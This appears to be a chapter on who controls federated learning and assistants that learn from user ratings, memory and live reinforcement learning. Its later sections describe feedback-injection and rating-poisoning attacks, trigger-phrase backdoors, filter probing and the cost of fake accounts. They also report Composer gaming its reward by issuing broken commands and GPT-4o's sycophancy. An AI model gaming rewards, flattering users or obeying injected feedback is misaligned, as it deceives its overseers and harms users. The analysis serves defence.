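Reading the log well takes expertise. Cheu and colleagues give an example from their system, which sets some limits automatically from the data. Suppose Alice's upload belongs either to the category "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". A program sorts 100 uploads by their number of categories and uses the 83rd value as a limit. A dishonest operator could add 82 fake uploads with one category and 17 with two. Alice's upload would then determine the 83rd value, so a limit of 2 would reveal that her upload belongs to the "embarrassing" category.

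Cheu and colleagues prevent this by adding noise when they choose the limit. If a program left out that noise, a reader could easily miss the problem, because the final results would still be noisy and the limit would look like a harmless technical setting.

Even an unread log has some value, because a journalist, regulator or former employee could examine the company's published programs years later. But finding a flaw that late can't protect the people whose data the program has already used. Google could reduce that risk by publishing each policy several weeks before any phone accepts it and paying independent reviewers to read it during that time.

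## Dividing the operator's powers among several organisations

Public logs and attestation help outsiders catch an operator that breaks its published rules, but the operator still writes the rules. An alternative is to divide the operator's powers among several organisations so that none can act alone. Hospitals that train a model together can do this by contract. Some consumer systems use cryptography to divide a narrower set of powers. In these systems, two organisations each hold half of every report a phone sends, and neither can read the report alone.

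### Consortia and in-house systems

Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, asked what kind of organisation should run the server. They consulted 15 experts from health, finance and energy through a workshop and follow-up discussions, then built a framework with three layers of decisions:

1. The data market: do the participants compete over data or collaborate? Banks normally compete, but they may still work together on a shared problem such as fraud.
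2. The infrastructure: does a central server combine the updates, or do clients exchange them directly?
3. Ownership: does one organisation own the trained model, or do several share it?

The answers lead to one of two main archetypes. In a collaborative market with shared ownership, Barbereau and colleagues expect a consortium, whose members stay independent but make decisions together. In a competitive market where one company owns the model, they expect that company to run everything in-house, as Google does for Gboard.

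The paper applies the framework to only four systems, Gboard and three medical consortia. It associates consortia with decentralised infrastructure, yet it classifies one of the three, a radiology network named RACOON, as centralised. The framework is therefore more useful as a checklist than for predicting which arrangement will emerge. RACOON also suggests that members can share power and still use a central server, provided they jointly control whoever runs it.

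### What the members have to agree on

A consortium has to agree in writing on many things that Google decides internally for Gboard. The table combines points from Barbereau and colleagues with advice from GovTech Singapore's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations*.

| Question | What the agreement should cover |
|---|---|
| Who may join? | Admission, suspension, and the minimum quality and amount of data |
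| Who sets the task? | The purpose of the federation and the permitted uses of the model |
| Who runs the server? | A member, a jointly owned company or an outsider, and each party's security duties |
| Who approves a release? | Who signs off, and which tests of accuracy, fairness and privacy the model must pass |
| Who owns the model? | Licences, access, publication rights and models that members derive from it |
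| What happens on exit? | What the departing member keeps, what the others delete, and who holds the rights if the agreement ends |

One of the three medical consortia, the Federated Tumor Segmentation project (FeTS), trained a tumour-detection model on data from 71 sites across six continents. Its members share ownership of the model. Governance in FeTS consisted of defining the problem and coordinating the sites. Whoever defines the problem has a lot of influence, because the definition determines what the model is for. With 71 sites, most members probably accepted a definition that others had drafted.

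Barbereau and colleagues do not describe how FeTS approves a release or what a departing site may keep. A research project can postpone those questions, but they become urgent once somebody wants to sell the model.

According to the same framework, whoever starts a collaboration usually controls it, because they largely decide how the members will relate to one another. A commercial initiator could use that position to lock the others in. GovTech Singapore advises starting with two or three participants and adding more only when the system is stable. This is sensible engineering, but it means two or three organisations will write the rules for everyone who joins later. It also weakens secrecy at the start, because secure aggregation cannot hide participants' updates from each other when there are only two of them.

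An outsider could run the server instead. Barbereau and colleagues suggest that a financial regulator could oversee training for banks that want a joint fraud detector, since the regulator has no commercial interest in the result. But a regulator can punish the banks it supervises, so they might hesitate to send it anything revealing. Secure aggregation would reduce that worry by showing the regulator only the sum of the banks' model updates.

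### Why a hospital has more say than a phone owner

Each member's bargaining power depends on what would happen if it left. Suppose that ten hospitals hold equal amounts of similar data, and that a model's error rate is 20% divided by the square root of the number of hospitals training it. (Real models improve in less regular ways, but they also gain less from each new member.)

| Hospitals | Error rate |
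|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% |
| 2 | 14.1% |
| 9 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 6.3% |

If one hospital leaves, the error rate for the other nine rises from 6.3% to 6.7%. The departing hospital would lose far more, because a model trained only on its own data would be wrong 20% of the time. Its threat to leave is therefore weak unless the agreement lets it keep the latest shared model. With that right, it would lose only later improvements, and the others would have to take its objections more seriously.

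Barbereau and colleagues expect a dispute within consortia, in which early members may argue that latecomers deserve a smaller reward because their data adds less. In the same example, the second hospital cut the error rate by 5.9 percentage points and the tenth by 0.3. But once all ten have joined, losing any one of them would do the same damage, regardless of when it joined. A better reason to give early members extra reward is the risk they took by joining before anyone knew whether the model would work.

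A hospital with unusual data has more leverage. If the only children's hospital in the group left, the others might have no good way to make the model work for children. It would not have this leverage if none of the others treated children.

A phone owner has none of these advantages, because Google loses almost nothing when one phone stops contributing. A hospital's lawyers can also refuse to sign until the terms change, and can sue if another member breaks them. A phone owner cannot negotiate terms with Google and can only turn contribution on or off.

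### Deadlock and small members

Giving every member a veto protects all of them, but it can make decisions very slow. Suppose each member approves a typical proposal with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all ten hospitals approve is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$$

If each member independently had a 95% chance of approving a proposal, the chance of unanimous approval among 71 members, as in FeTS, would be $0.95^{71}$, or less than 3%. With ten members, a rule that required only seven votes would pass the proposal 99.9% of the time. In practice members would negotiate before voting, which would make unanimity more likely than calculated here but would also take time.

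Under majority voting, nine general hospitals could keep approving models that work badly for the children's hospital. Giving hospitals votes in proportion to their data could be worse. If one hospital has 50,000 records and nine others have 5,000 each, the large one holds 53% of the records and could pass any proposal alone. Federated averaging would also give it 53% of the weight in every average. Barbereau and colleagues expect members with more data, or a larger share of the market, to exploit their position in negotiations.

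A reasonable compromise would be to decide routine releases by majority vote and require unanimity for new uses of the data or changes in ownership. The hospital that treats children could also ask for a release test on children's records, which would protect it without letting it block everything else.

Some small organisations may never get a vote because they can't meet the requirements for taking part. GovTech Singapore notes that each participant may need its own computing environment, certificates, storage, monitoring and support. It also recommends that agreements set minimum contributions, which prevent free riding. A rural clinic with few patients and no engineers may be unable to meet these requirements, even if its patients differ from those of the large hospitals.

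### Splitting pandemic reports between two servers

Phone owners can't realistically sign a consortium agreement, so consumer systems have divided the operator's role among organisations. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that used Bluetooth to warn people who had been near someone with the virus. Health authorities wanted to know how many warnings phones had displayed without learning who had received one.

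Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes how five parties divided the work in the United States. One was the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit that runs Let's Encrypt, which issues encryption certificates to many websites.

| Organisation | What it did | What it could read |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google, each for its own phones | Checked that phones were genuine, removed network addresses and forwarded the encrypted halves | No reports |
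| ISRG | Added up one half of the reports | Random-looking numbers |
| National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Added up the other half | Random-looking numbers |
| MITRE Corporation | Combined the two totals for the health authorities | Totals only |

The two aggregators used a version of Prio to check the reports and add them up. MITRE discarded any batch if the two had counted different reports. Either aggregator could in effect have vetoed the results by withholding its total, because the other's total was useless alone. However, this gave ISRG no power to decide what the phones measured.

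Both users and their health authority had to opt in before phones sent anything. While the system was running in eleven states and Washington, D.C., ISRG reported that it had aggregated more than two billion device metrics.

### What the two servers could do together

Privacy depended heavily on the two aggregators not combining their data. Before splitting its report, each phone flipped every yes-or-no entry with a probability of $1/(e^8+1)$, or about 1 in 3,000. A report with 30 entries would come through unchanged about 99% of the time. If ISRG and NIH had pooled their halves, they could have read nearly all such reports accurately. They would still have needed help from Apple or Google to connect a report to a phone's network address.

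If the aggregators kept their halves separate, the small amount of noise from each phone added up. With 100,000 phones, $\varepsilon$ was below 0.84, except with a probability of one in 100,000. With 10,000 phones, the proven bound was 8, no better than a single phone's noise provided alone. People in small states could therefore get a weaker guarantee, as Portuguese typists do.

People still had to trust Apple and Google even though the servers were divided. The companies' software split the reports, and phones accepted the aggregators' encryption keys because an Apple service had certified them. The two companies could also end the system, and they shut down exposure notifications on 18 September 2023, according to Wehealth's *Exposure Notifications*. The other organisations could not have continued without the companies' software.

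*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes the practical difficulties of the arrangement from ISRG's side. A full test needed two phones to simulate an exposure, a server to receive their reports and both aggregators. At least three organisations had to coordinate each test without a common release process or a shared calendar. Faults were hard to trace because a corrupted intermediate result looked exactly like a correct one, as the privacy design required.

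The engineers also put the two aggregators on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that nobody could reassemble the reports in one place. A program on Amazon's cloud had to exchange credentials four times before it could read a file on Google's. Geoghegan warns that each part of this setup was another chance to leave a security hole. Splitting trust can therefore create weaknesses that a single operator would not have.

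### Firefox and the question of consent

Mozilla used a similar design for its Firefox browser. It wanted to know which websites had become slow, but collecting this data openly would have revealed people's browsing histories. Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) announced that ISRG would run an aggregator through a service named Divvi Up. Pitman's *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (2023) explains that one half of each report goes to Divvi Up and the other to an aggregator run by Mozilla, which also combines the totals.

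Mozilla therefore holds half of every report itself, whereas Apple and Google held no readable half in the pandemic system. Firefox users depend on ISRG to refuse if Mozilla asks for the other half. Mozilla argues that ISRG has staked its reputation on refusing. That is a real incentive, but the two organisations could compare their halves in private without changing the published totals, so ISRG's reputation is at risk only if an insider might reveal what they did.

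ISRG has some ties to the companies it might have to refuse. One of its ten directors is a Mozilla employee (ISRG, 2025), and Meta has funded Divvi Up (ISRG, *Divvi Up Receives Funding from Internet Society Foundation and Meta*). But Divvi Up brought in only 9% of ISRG's income in the first ten months of 2025, so ISRG could probably afford to lose a customer, and one director out of ten has little control. These ties don't suggest that ISRG would cheat, but an operator choosing a second organisation should check for them.

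In 2024 Mozilla faced a complaint over a related feature, which would have used the same split reports to tell advertisers how many people saw an advert and later bought something. *Firefox tracks you with “privacy preserving” feature* (2024), by the Austrian digital rights group noyb, announced the complaint to Austria's data protection authority. noyb objected that Mozilla had switched the feature on by default without telling or asking users, and it wanted Mozilla to make the feature opt-in and delete any unlawfully processed data. Mozilla defended the feature but admitted that it "should have done more", according to TechRadar's *Mozilla stands by its controversial privacy feature*.

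Mozilla's *Privacy-Preserving Attribution* now says the feature was "never activated" and that Mozilla later removed it. Mozilla had planned to test it on only two of its own websites. The claim that it was never activated could be accurate even if Mozilla turned on the setting in people's browsers, as long as it never ran the measurement behind it.

Even if ISRG had done everything correctly, the complaint would still have made sense. A second aggregator can stop Mozilla from reading one person's report, but it doesn't ensure that the person wanted to help advertisers. The pandemic system required people's consent first, which it could have done just as easily with a single server.

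Users could have more say if the organisation running the second server answered to them. A consumer association, for example, could refuse to add up reports from any collection that people had not agreed to join, and the operator could get round this only by changing the software. The association would need money and engineers, and training a model would take far more computing than counting warnings or slow websites. ISRG is working with other internet engineers on a method called Private Inexpensive Norm Enforcement, which is meant to extend this kind of aggregation to machine learning.

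## Mapping who decides what in an assistant that learns from users

Typing changes Gboard's shared model only through a training run that ends in a release. An AI assistant's behaviour can change through use in at least four ways, and a person who has a particular power over one of them may not have it over another.

| Power | Memory for one user | Chats and ratings in later training | Reinforcement learning on live use | Lessons shared across users |
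|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The user, by chatting or asking the assistant to remember something | Users who chat or rate answers | Users who accept, ignore or complain about the output | A user who corrects an answer |
| Admit | The operator's software, which picks what to keep | The operator | The operator | The operator's filters |
| Combine | The operator's software, which adds relevant notes to a new chat | The operator, which weighs ratings against other goals | The operator, through a scoring formula | The operator's software, which picks stored examples |
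| Release | No separate step | The operator, after tests | The operator, after quick tests | No new model to test |
| Undo | The user, by deleting notes | The operator | The operator | The operator, by deleting the example |

### Memory for one user

ChatGPT keeps two kinds of information about a person. Saved memories stay until the person deletes them, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work*, while details from past chats change as the software revises what seems useful. OpenAI calls the background process that selects these details "dreaming". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that factual recall in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026.

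Users have more power to undo changes here than on any other route, but they need to know which setting does what. According to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*, turning off the use of past chats schedules the information remembered from them for deletion within 30 days. Turning off saved memories doesn't erase them, and deleting a chat doesn't delete a memory that came from it, so a person who wants ChatGPT to forget about her divorce may have to delete both the chat and the memory.

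A private note doesn't change the shared model, so this route alone involves no write authority. But the note can also enter another route, because OpenAI may use saved memories as well as chats to improve its models if the person has left the training setting on, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*.

### Chats and ratings in later training

ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn it off and keep their chat history. Turning it off affects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, so it does not withdraw what the user has already contributed.

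Anthropic moved to a similar default in 2025. From 25 September, it could train on people's conversations with Claude unless they disabled the setting, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025). The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and Anthropic keeps data for five years instead of 30 days if the user allows training, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* says that deleted conversations will not be used in future training, but deleting a conversation does not change a model that has already learned from it.

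Ratings are an exception to the opt-out. If a person has switched training off and then gives an answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Someone who objects to one sentence of medical advice could let OpenAI train on everything she said about her illness in that conversation. OpenAI also makes an exception for Daybreak, its programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, and has a separate switch for the files and other context that its coding tool Codex can access.

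Businesses are better protected, since OpenAI does not train on their data by default. But Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* warns commercial customers that if they give feedback with the thumbs buttons, Anthropic may train on their chats and coding sessions. An employee who rates a response could therefore share a conversation that the company expected to stay out of training.

Much of this wording establishes only what the companies may do, but OpenAI has provided firmer evidence by describing how ratings enter training. After teaching a model from example answers, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can supply one of these signals, alongside others for accuracy and safety. OpenAI's *Expanding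 on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the choice of signals and their relative weights shapes how the finished model behaves. OpenAI makes that choice, much as Gboard's engineers choose the combining rule.

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year, or about one every ten weeks. That pace was slow enough to allow testing before each release.

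### Reinforcement learning on live use

Cursor updates its models far more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the scoring with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected score for showing it is

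$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance scores +0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance scores −0.15, so the model learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. Cursor's engineers could move that threshold to 50% by scoring the two outcomes at +0.5 and −0.5, and the same clicks would then train a model that makes fewer suggestions. With the real, more complicated formula, the new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

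This method requires users' reactions to the current model, not an older version, so Cursor has to release the new version after each training step before it can collect data for the next one. In September 2025, this cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Unlike Gboard's typists, Cursor's users work with partly trained versions, so the decision to release a model is now made during training instead of at the end.

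Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, follows a similar cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the team collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The team then runs standard tests and deploys the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. In a live test of this training, Composer's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

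If Cursor released a version every five hours, a two-week live test would span about 67 versions. Such a test can show that the training process helps on average, but each version reaches users after only a few hours of checks. Users will probably run into faults in their work that the standard tests don't cover.

Programmers who use Cursor can keep their data out of training by turning on Privacy Mode. When it is off, the company may train on code, prompts and editor actions, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The setting doesn't let programmers choose a version of the assistant that has stopped changing.

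### Lessons shared across users

An assistant can also store one person's correction and show it to the model when somebody else asks a similar question. Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, tested this design by rebuilding Jigsaw on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Jigsaw is a research system that retrieves earlier users' feedback as examples when generating code. They submitted feedback with hidden instructions, and the system then offered other users code that ran remote commands, linked to malicious websites or displayed spam.

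Averaging doesn't protect the model from bad stored examples. Gboard averages a bad update with thousands of others, but a stored example can reach the model almost alone whenever a question matches it. A bad example is easier to fix, though, because the operator can delete it without retraining anything, provided someone notices it.

Filtering feedback offered limited protection. Sun and colleagues describe how an attacker can learn what a hidden filter accepts by sending several groups of feedback, each built to satisfy different rules, and seeing which groups affect the system. They also planted backdoors in a code-completion model that kept training on feedback, and the existing defences they examined were ineffective.

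One survey found seven kinds of components in coding assistants that can learn from feedback, including the filters that block insecure code. An attacker could therefore teach a filter to let insecure code through without changing the main model.

It is unclear whether any large consumer assistant shares lessons between strangers in this way. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's memory as a way to personalise answers.

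### What the companies do not disclose

Anyone who knows Gboard's clipping bound and cohort size can calculate the most that one phone can change the average, but outsiders can't calculate the equivalent for a ChatGPT rating. OpenAI's descriptions of its 2025 update don't give the number of ratings or their weight, and they don't mention a limit on how many ratings one account can contribute. Cursor's posts about Tab and Composer don't mention a per-user limit or a check for hostile users either.

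According to *Is my data used for model training*, Anthropic unlinks feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects people who rate sensitive conversations, but it could also make it harder to notice that one person submitted 300 similar ratings, unless Anthropic checks beforehand. Gboard has the same difficulty because its phones are anonymous.

### Teaching a falsehood with ratings

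In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked what an ordinary user could do with ratings alone. Their attacker chooses the prompts and the ratings, but the model writes all the answers. This attacker is much weaker than one who edits the training data, or one who has rooted a phone and writes its updates by hand.

The attacker gets around this by wording questions so that the model gives a false answer about half the time, then rating the false answers up and the true ones down. The model needs to give both kinds of answer because ratings can't reinforce a false answer it never gives, and they would change little if it always gave one.

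The researchers tested this on two open models with about 7 billion parameters, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and report their main results for Zephyr. They trained it on 2,000 rated examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One of the false claims was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists.

When the model had to pick between two answers, it chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure rose to 65% if the attacker's prompts also included the question other people would later ask, and to 97% if the attacker had direct access to the training data. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so an operator who relied on such a test would have missed the attack.

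Guessing at random between two answers gives 50%, so the simpler attack left the model more undecided than convinced. When the model was asked about the animal without a choice of answers, it went back to what it had known before the attack. In a preliminary test, even with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, only 16% of answers to open questions contained false statements.

Insecure code was easier to teach. In open-ended programming tasks, 60% of the model's solutions switched off a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than making it deny something it knows. If so, a bad practice that is already common is the more worrying target for an attacker, and a reviewer might also be more likely to approve it.

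The researchers simulated the whole feedback pipeline, assembling the ratings themselves and training open models. The results therefore don't show that anyone could do this to ChatGPT or Claude, whose operators may filter ratings in ways they don't publish. GPT-5 gave the attacker's answer 43% of the time when prompted in this way, but nobody trained it on the ratings. The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the tests used a method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. With one that learns from pairs of answers, the paper reports effects of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones, though it calls them comparable.

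The poisoned share was high, too. A service that collected a million ratings would need 100,000 hostile ones to reach 10%.

### When the number matters more than the share

That last objection depends on honest ratings diluting hostile ones. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false financial news, such as a report of a sharp fall in share prices. Before any attack, the model chose the false story 34% of the time. With 10,000 honest examples, about 100 for each poisoned one, it still chose the false story 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

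Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Some documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough.

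Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, which was trained on the standard amount of text for its size. If the attack's success had depended on the share of poisoned text, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 poisoned documents.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a language model into an assistant. An attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, as long as the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

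Honest contributions dilute an attack only if they push against it, as with the edge-case backdoors in federated learning. Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary feedback is mostly unrelated to the attacker's subject and so does little to cancel the attack. People who rate recipes and travel plans supply no evidence about the wag, however many of them there are.

Souly and colleagues did not test ratings. Their attackers wrote whole training documents, and the backdoors trained from scratch only made the models produce gibberish. The researchers did not test whether such backdoors survive later safety training, and further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Neither team limited how much one contributor could add, so a cap might change the results. It is safest for an operator not to cite the size of its user base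 as evidence that a few hundred hostile ratings are harmless.

### Honest ratings that misled GPT-4o

The best-documented failure of learning from ratings, which involved no attacker, was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made ChatGPT markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

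The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

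A made-up example shows how a change of weights can do this. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The main signal gives praise a score of 0.3 and honest criticism 0.6, while users' ratings give praise 0.9 and criticism 0.5. If ratings have 20% of the weight, criticism wins:

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.58 \qquad\qquad 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

With equal weights, praise wins by 0.60 to 0.55. Nobody has changed a rating or lied in one.

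Robust aggregation would not have helped, because most users' honest reactions were training the model to flatter. A median of the ratings would still have favoured praise, and a filter might have removed the few people who gave flattery a thumbs-down.

The release gate failed as well. OpenAI's live tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they partly checked the model against the same signal it had been trained on. The small group of users in the test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and launched based on the other results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

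The power to undo worked much better. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That was quick for a service of this size, but the rollback could not reverse any decisions people had made on the sycophantic model's advice. OpenAI has since promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release.

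Users had supplied the ratings, and their reactions after launch helped reveal the fault, but they could not make any of the decisions. OpenAI chose how much weight to give their ratings, overruled its own testers who had doubts, and withdrew the model.

### Where assistants differ from keyboards

An attacker has to buy or hijack phones to influence Gboard, but to influence an assistant, they may need only accounts. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker can create bot accounts that agree to share feedback, and that some coding assistants are free. If a hundred ratings are enough, as in the financial-news experiment, and the operator sets no limit per account, one person could supply them in a few evenings.

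Every prediction a keyboard makes has a right answer, which is the word the person types next. A question like "Should I leave my job?" has no such answer. A thumbs-up might mean that the reply was true, kind, or merely what the person hoped to hear. Cursor measures whether an edit stays in the code, which is closer to the keyboard's measure, but code with a security hole can stay in place for months. The more open-ended the task, the more the result depends on how the operator interprets its users' reactions.

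An assistant also covers a wider range of subjects than Gboard does. Most of the words in Gboard's vocabulary are used by many people every day, but an assistant will answer questions about a village clinic or a company with forty customers. Hardly anyone rates those answers, so a competitor with a dozen accounts could easily outnumber the honest raters.

An assistant's mistakes can also do more harm than a keyboard's. A typist sees a wrong suggestion and carries on, but Composer edits files and runs commands, and a programmer who has delegated a long task may not read every line. A learned preference for insecure code could then spread through many companies' software before anyone traced it to the model.

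Finally, users of an assistant respond to text that the model wrote. A keyboard's suggestions influence typing a little, but people mostly type what they meant to. An assistant's answers determine what users can accept or reject, so the model affects its own training data.

Jackson and colleagues give two examples from Composer. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session could not count against it. It also learned to ask the user a question instead of attempting a risky edit, because it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling sharply and changed the reward.

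Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with live users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will not put up with them. That is plausible for a coding tool that stops editing code, but much less reassuring when people enjoy the fault, as many of GPT-4o's users apparently did.

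## Choosing controls for a learning assistant

Suppose an assistant has 10 million users. Every night its operator trains the shared model on the 100,000 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that people gave its answers that day, and in the morning everyone gets the new version. The operator faces the same decisions as Gboard's engineers but has to make some of them differently, mainly because accounts are easy to create and few people rate answers on rare subjects.

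### What stays private, and who may contribute

Many corrections should never reach the shared model. If a user tells the assistant that she is a vet and wants short answers, it can keep a note just for her, but if she points out that it gave the wrong dose of a drug for cats, her correction could help other users. The safest way to separate the two is to let users decide. Notes and ordinary chats then stay out of training, and the shared model learns only from ratings that people submit for that purpose. The operator gives up a lot of data, but users know when they are contributing, provided the rating button makes clear how much of the conversation is sent with the rating.

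For ratings from the phone app, the operator can use attestation, as Google does for Gboard. That check wouldn't cover people who use the assistant in a web browser, so the operator needs another way to deter fake accounts. It could accept ratings only from subscribers, but if 5% of users paid, 500,000 people would shape the assistant for the other 9.5 million. Requiring accounts to be 90 days old seems fairer, since honest users only have to wait. An attacker could also wait, but would have to plan ahead.

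### Two hundred ratings on a rare topic

Imagine that 50 honest patients rate answers about a small-town clinic on the same day that an attacker submits 200 ratings in favour of false claims about it. His share looks very different depending on the total:

$$\frac{200}{100{,}000} = 0.2\% \qquad\qquad \frac{200}{50 + 200} = 80\%$$

The other 99,750 ratings concern other subjects and don't dilute the attack, so an operator who looked only at the first figure would miss it.

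An attack could realistically use 200 ratings. In the financial-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues, mixing 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false story from 34% to 81%. The effect did not extend to open-ended answers at that scale, so 200 ratings might not be enough to change what the assistant writes about the clinic.

The obvious defence is to cap the number of ratings each account can submit per night. To submit 200 ratings in a night, an attacker needs 40 accounts if the cap is five and 200 accounts if it is one. At ten cents an account, the stricter cap raises his cost from $4 to $20. If each account needed its own $25 phone, the cost would rise from $1,000 to $5,000. A cap therefore achieves very little when accounts cost almost nothing. Because the cap resets every night, the same accounts could also submit 6,000 ratings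 in a month.

A limit per topic works better. If each account may rate a given topic only once a year, the attacker needs 200 accounts for his 200 ratings and can't use those accounts on the clinic again that year. Honest users lose little, because few people need to rate the same clinic twice. But the operator has to decide what counts as a topic. If it treats all clinics as one topic, the hostile ratings are hard to spot among thousands about other clinics, none of which counteract them. If it defines topics narrowly, the attacker can word his questions so that the software files them under several topics.

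The operator could also require a minimum number of independent contributors. Suppose ratings cannot change the model's answers on a topic until 1,000 different accounts have rated it, and 50 new patients rate the clinic every day. If the attacker uses all 200 accounts on the first day, the topic reaches the minimum after 16 days, with 800 honest ratings and 200 hostile ones. His share of the ratings falls from 80% on the first day to 20%. He would need at least 501 accounts to outnumber the patients, compared with 51 on the first day if there were no minimum.

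At ten cents each, though, 501 accounts cost about $50. An attacker with 800 accounts would reach the minimum in four days and have 80% of the ratings again. The operator therefore has to check that contributors are independent, for instance by looking for accounts that share a payment card or were created in the same hour, and to do this it must keep more information about its users. If the clinic has only 300 patients, the topic may never reach the minimum, even if every patient reports the same mistake.

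Human reviewers can settle some questions that counting ratings cannot. A reviewer can look up the clinic's opening hours or phone its reception. If 5% of the night's ratings concern rare topics, with five ratings on each, there are 1,000 topics to review. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 167 hours, which is a full eight-hour shift for about 21 people. A company with 10 million users could probably afford this, but the reviewers would read conversations that may be about illness or debt. They would also be less useful on matters of opinion, where they could only replace the users' judgement with their own.

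It is probably best to train on ratings only for topics that have passed the minimum, and to use ratings on rarer topics to alert reviewers. The limit per topic would still apply above the minimum. People who know about an unusual subject would then have less direct control over what the assistant learns than people who rate popular ones. But the 50 patients would lose a vote to 200 hostile accounts anyway, and a reviewer who checks the facts should side with the patients.

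### What the operator sees and how it combines ratings

The operator of an ordinary cloud assistant already has the conversation, because its servers generated the answers. Hiding ratings from the operator would protect very little and would make per-topic limits difficult to enforce. Limiting what each employee can see would be more useful. The operator could store each rating with its topic and a pseudonymous account number, keep the conversation elsewhere, and let a reviewer open it only when the topic needs checking.

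Protected hardware might eventually hide the conversation from the operator too. Daly and colleagues list three recent systems, from Apple, Google and Meta, that run large language models for phone users in such hardware or something similar. But those systems answer requests rather than train models, and so far Google has trained only small keyboard models in protected hardware.

The median would be a worse way to combine the ratings than the average. If each honest rating on the clinic counts as +1 and each hostile one as −1, the average of the 250 ratings is (50 − 200)/250, or −0.6, while the median is −1, which is what the attacker wanted. The median over all 100,000 ratings would be 0, as it was for the "outwith" speakers, and the patients would have no influence either. The operator should therefore use an average and rely on the limits per topic. It should also decide in advance how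 much weight ratings have against its other training goals, since the GPT-4o update went wrong even though the ratings were honest.

### Testing and undoing a nightly update

A nightly schedule leaves only a few hours for tests. The operator can also miss a slow decline by comparing each version only with the previous one. If each test tolerates a loss of half a point, the model could lose 15 points over 30 nights and still pass every test. Comparing each version with a fixed one from a month earlier would reveal the decline.

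Training every night but releasing only once a fortnight would be better still. The operator could then run a live test on 1% of users, or 100,000 people, for long enough to find problems that the standard tests miss. Users would wait up to two weeks for improvements, but the operator could store urgent corrections outside the model, where it can delete any that turn out to be wrong.

The operator also knows which subjects people rated, so it doesn't need to guess which rare ones to test. Before each release, it can ask the old and new versions the same questions on those subjects and list the answers that changed, along with the number of accounts whose ratings led to each change. A large change that came from a few dozen accounts should go to a reviewer.

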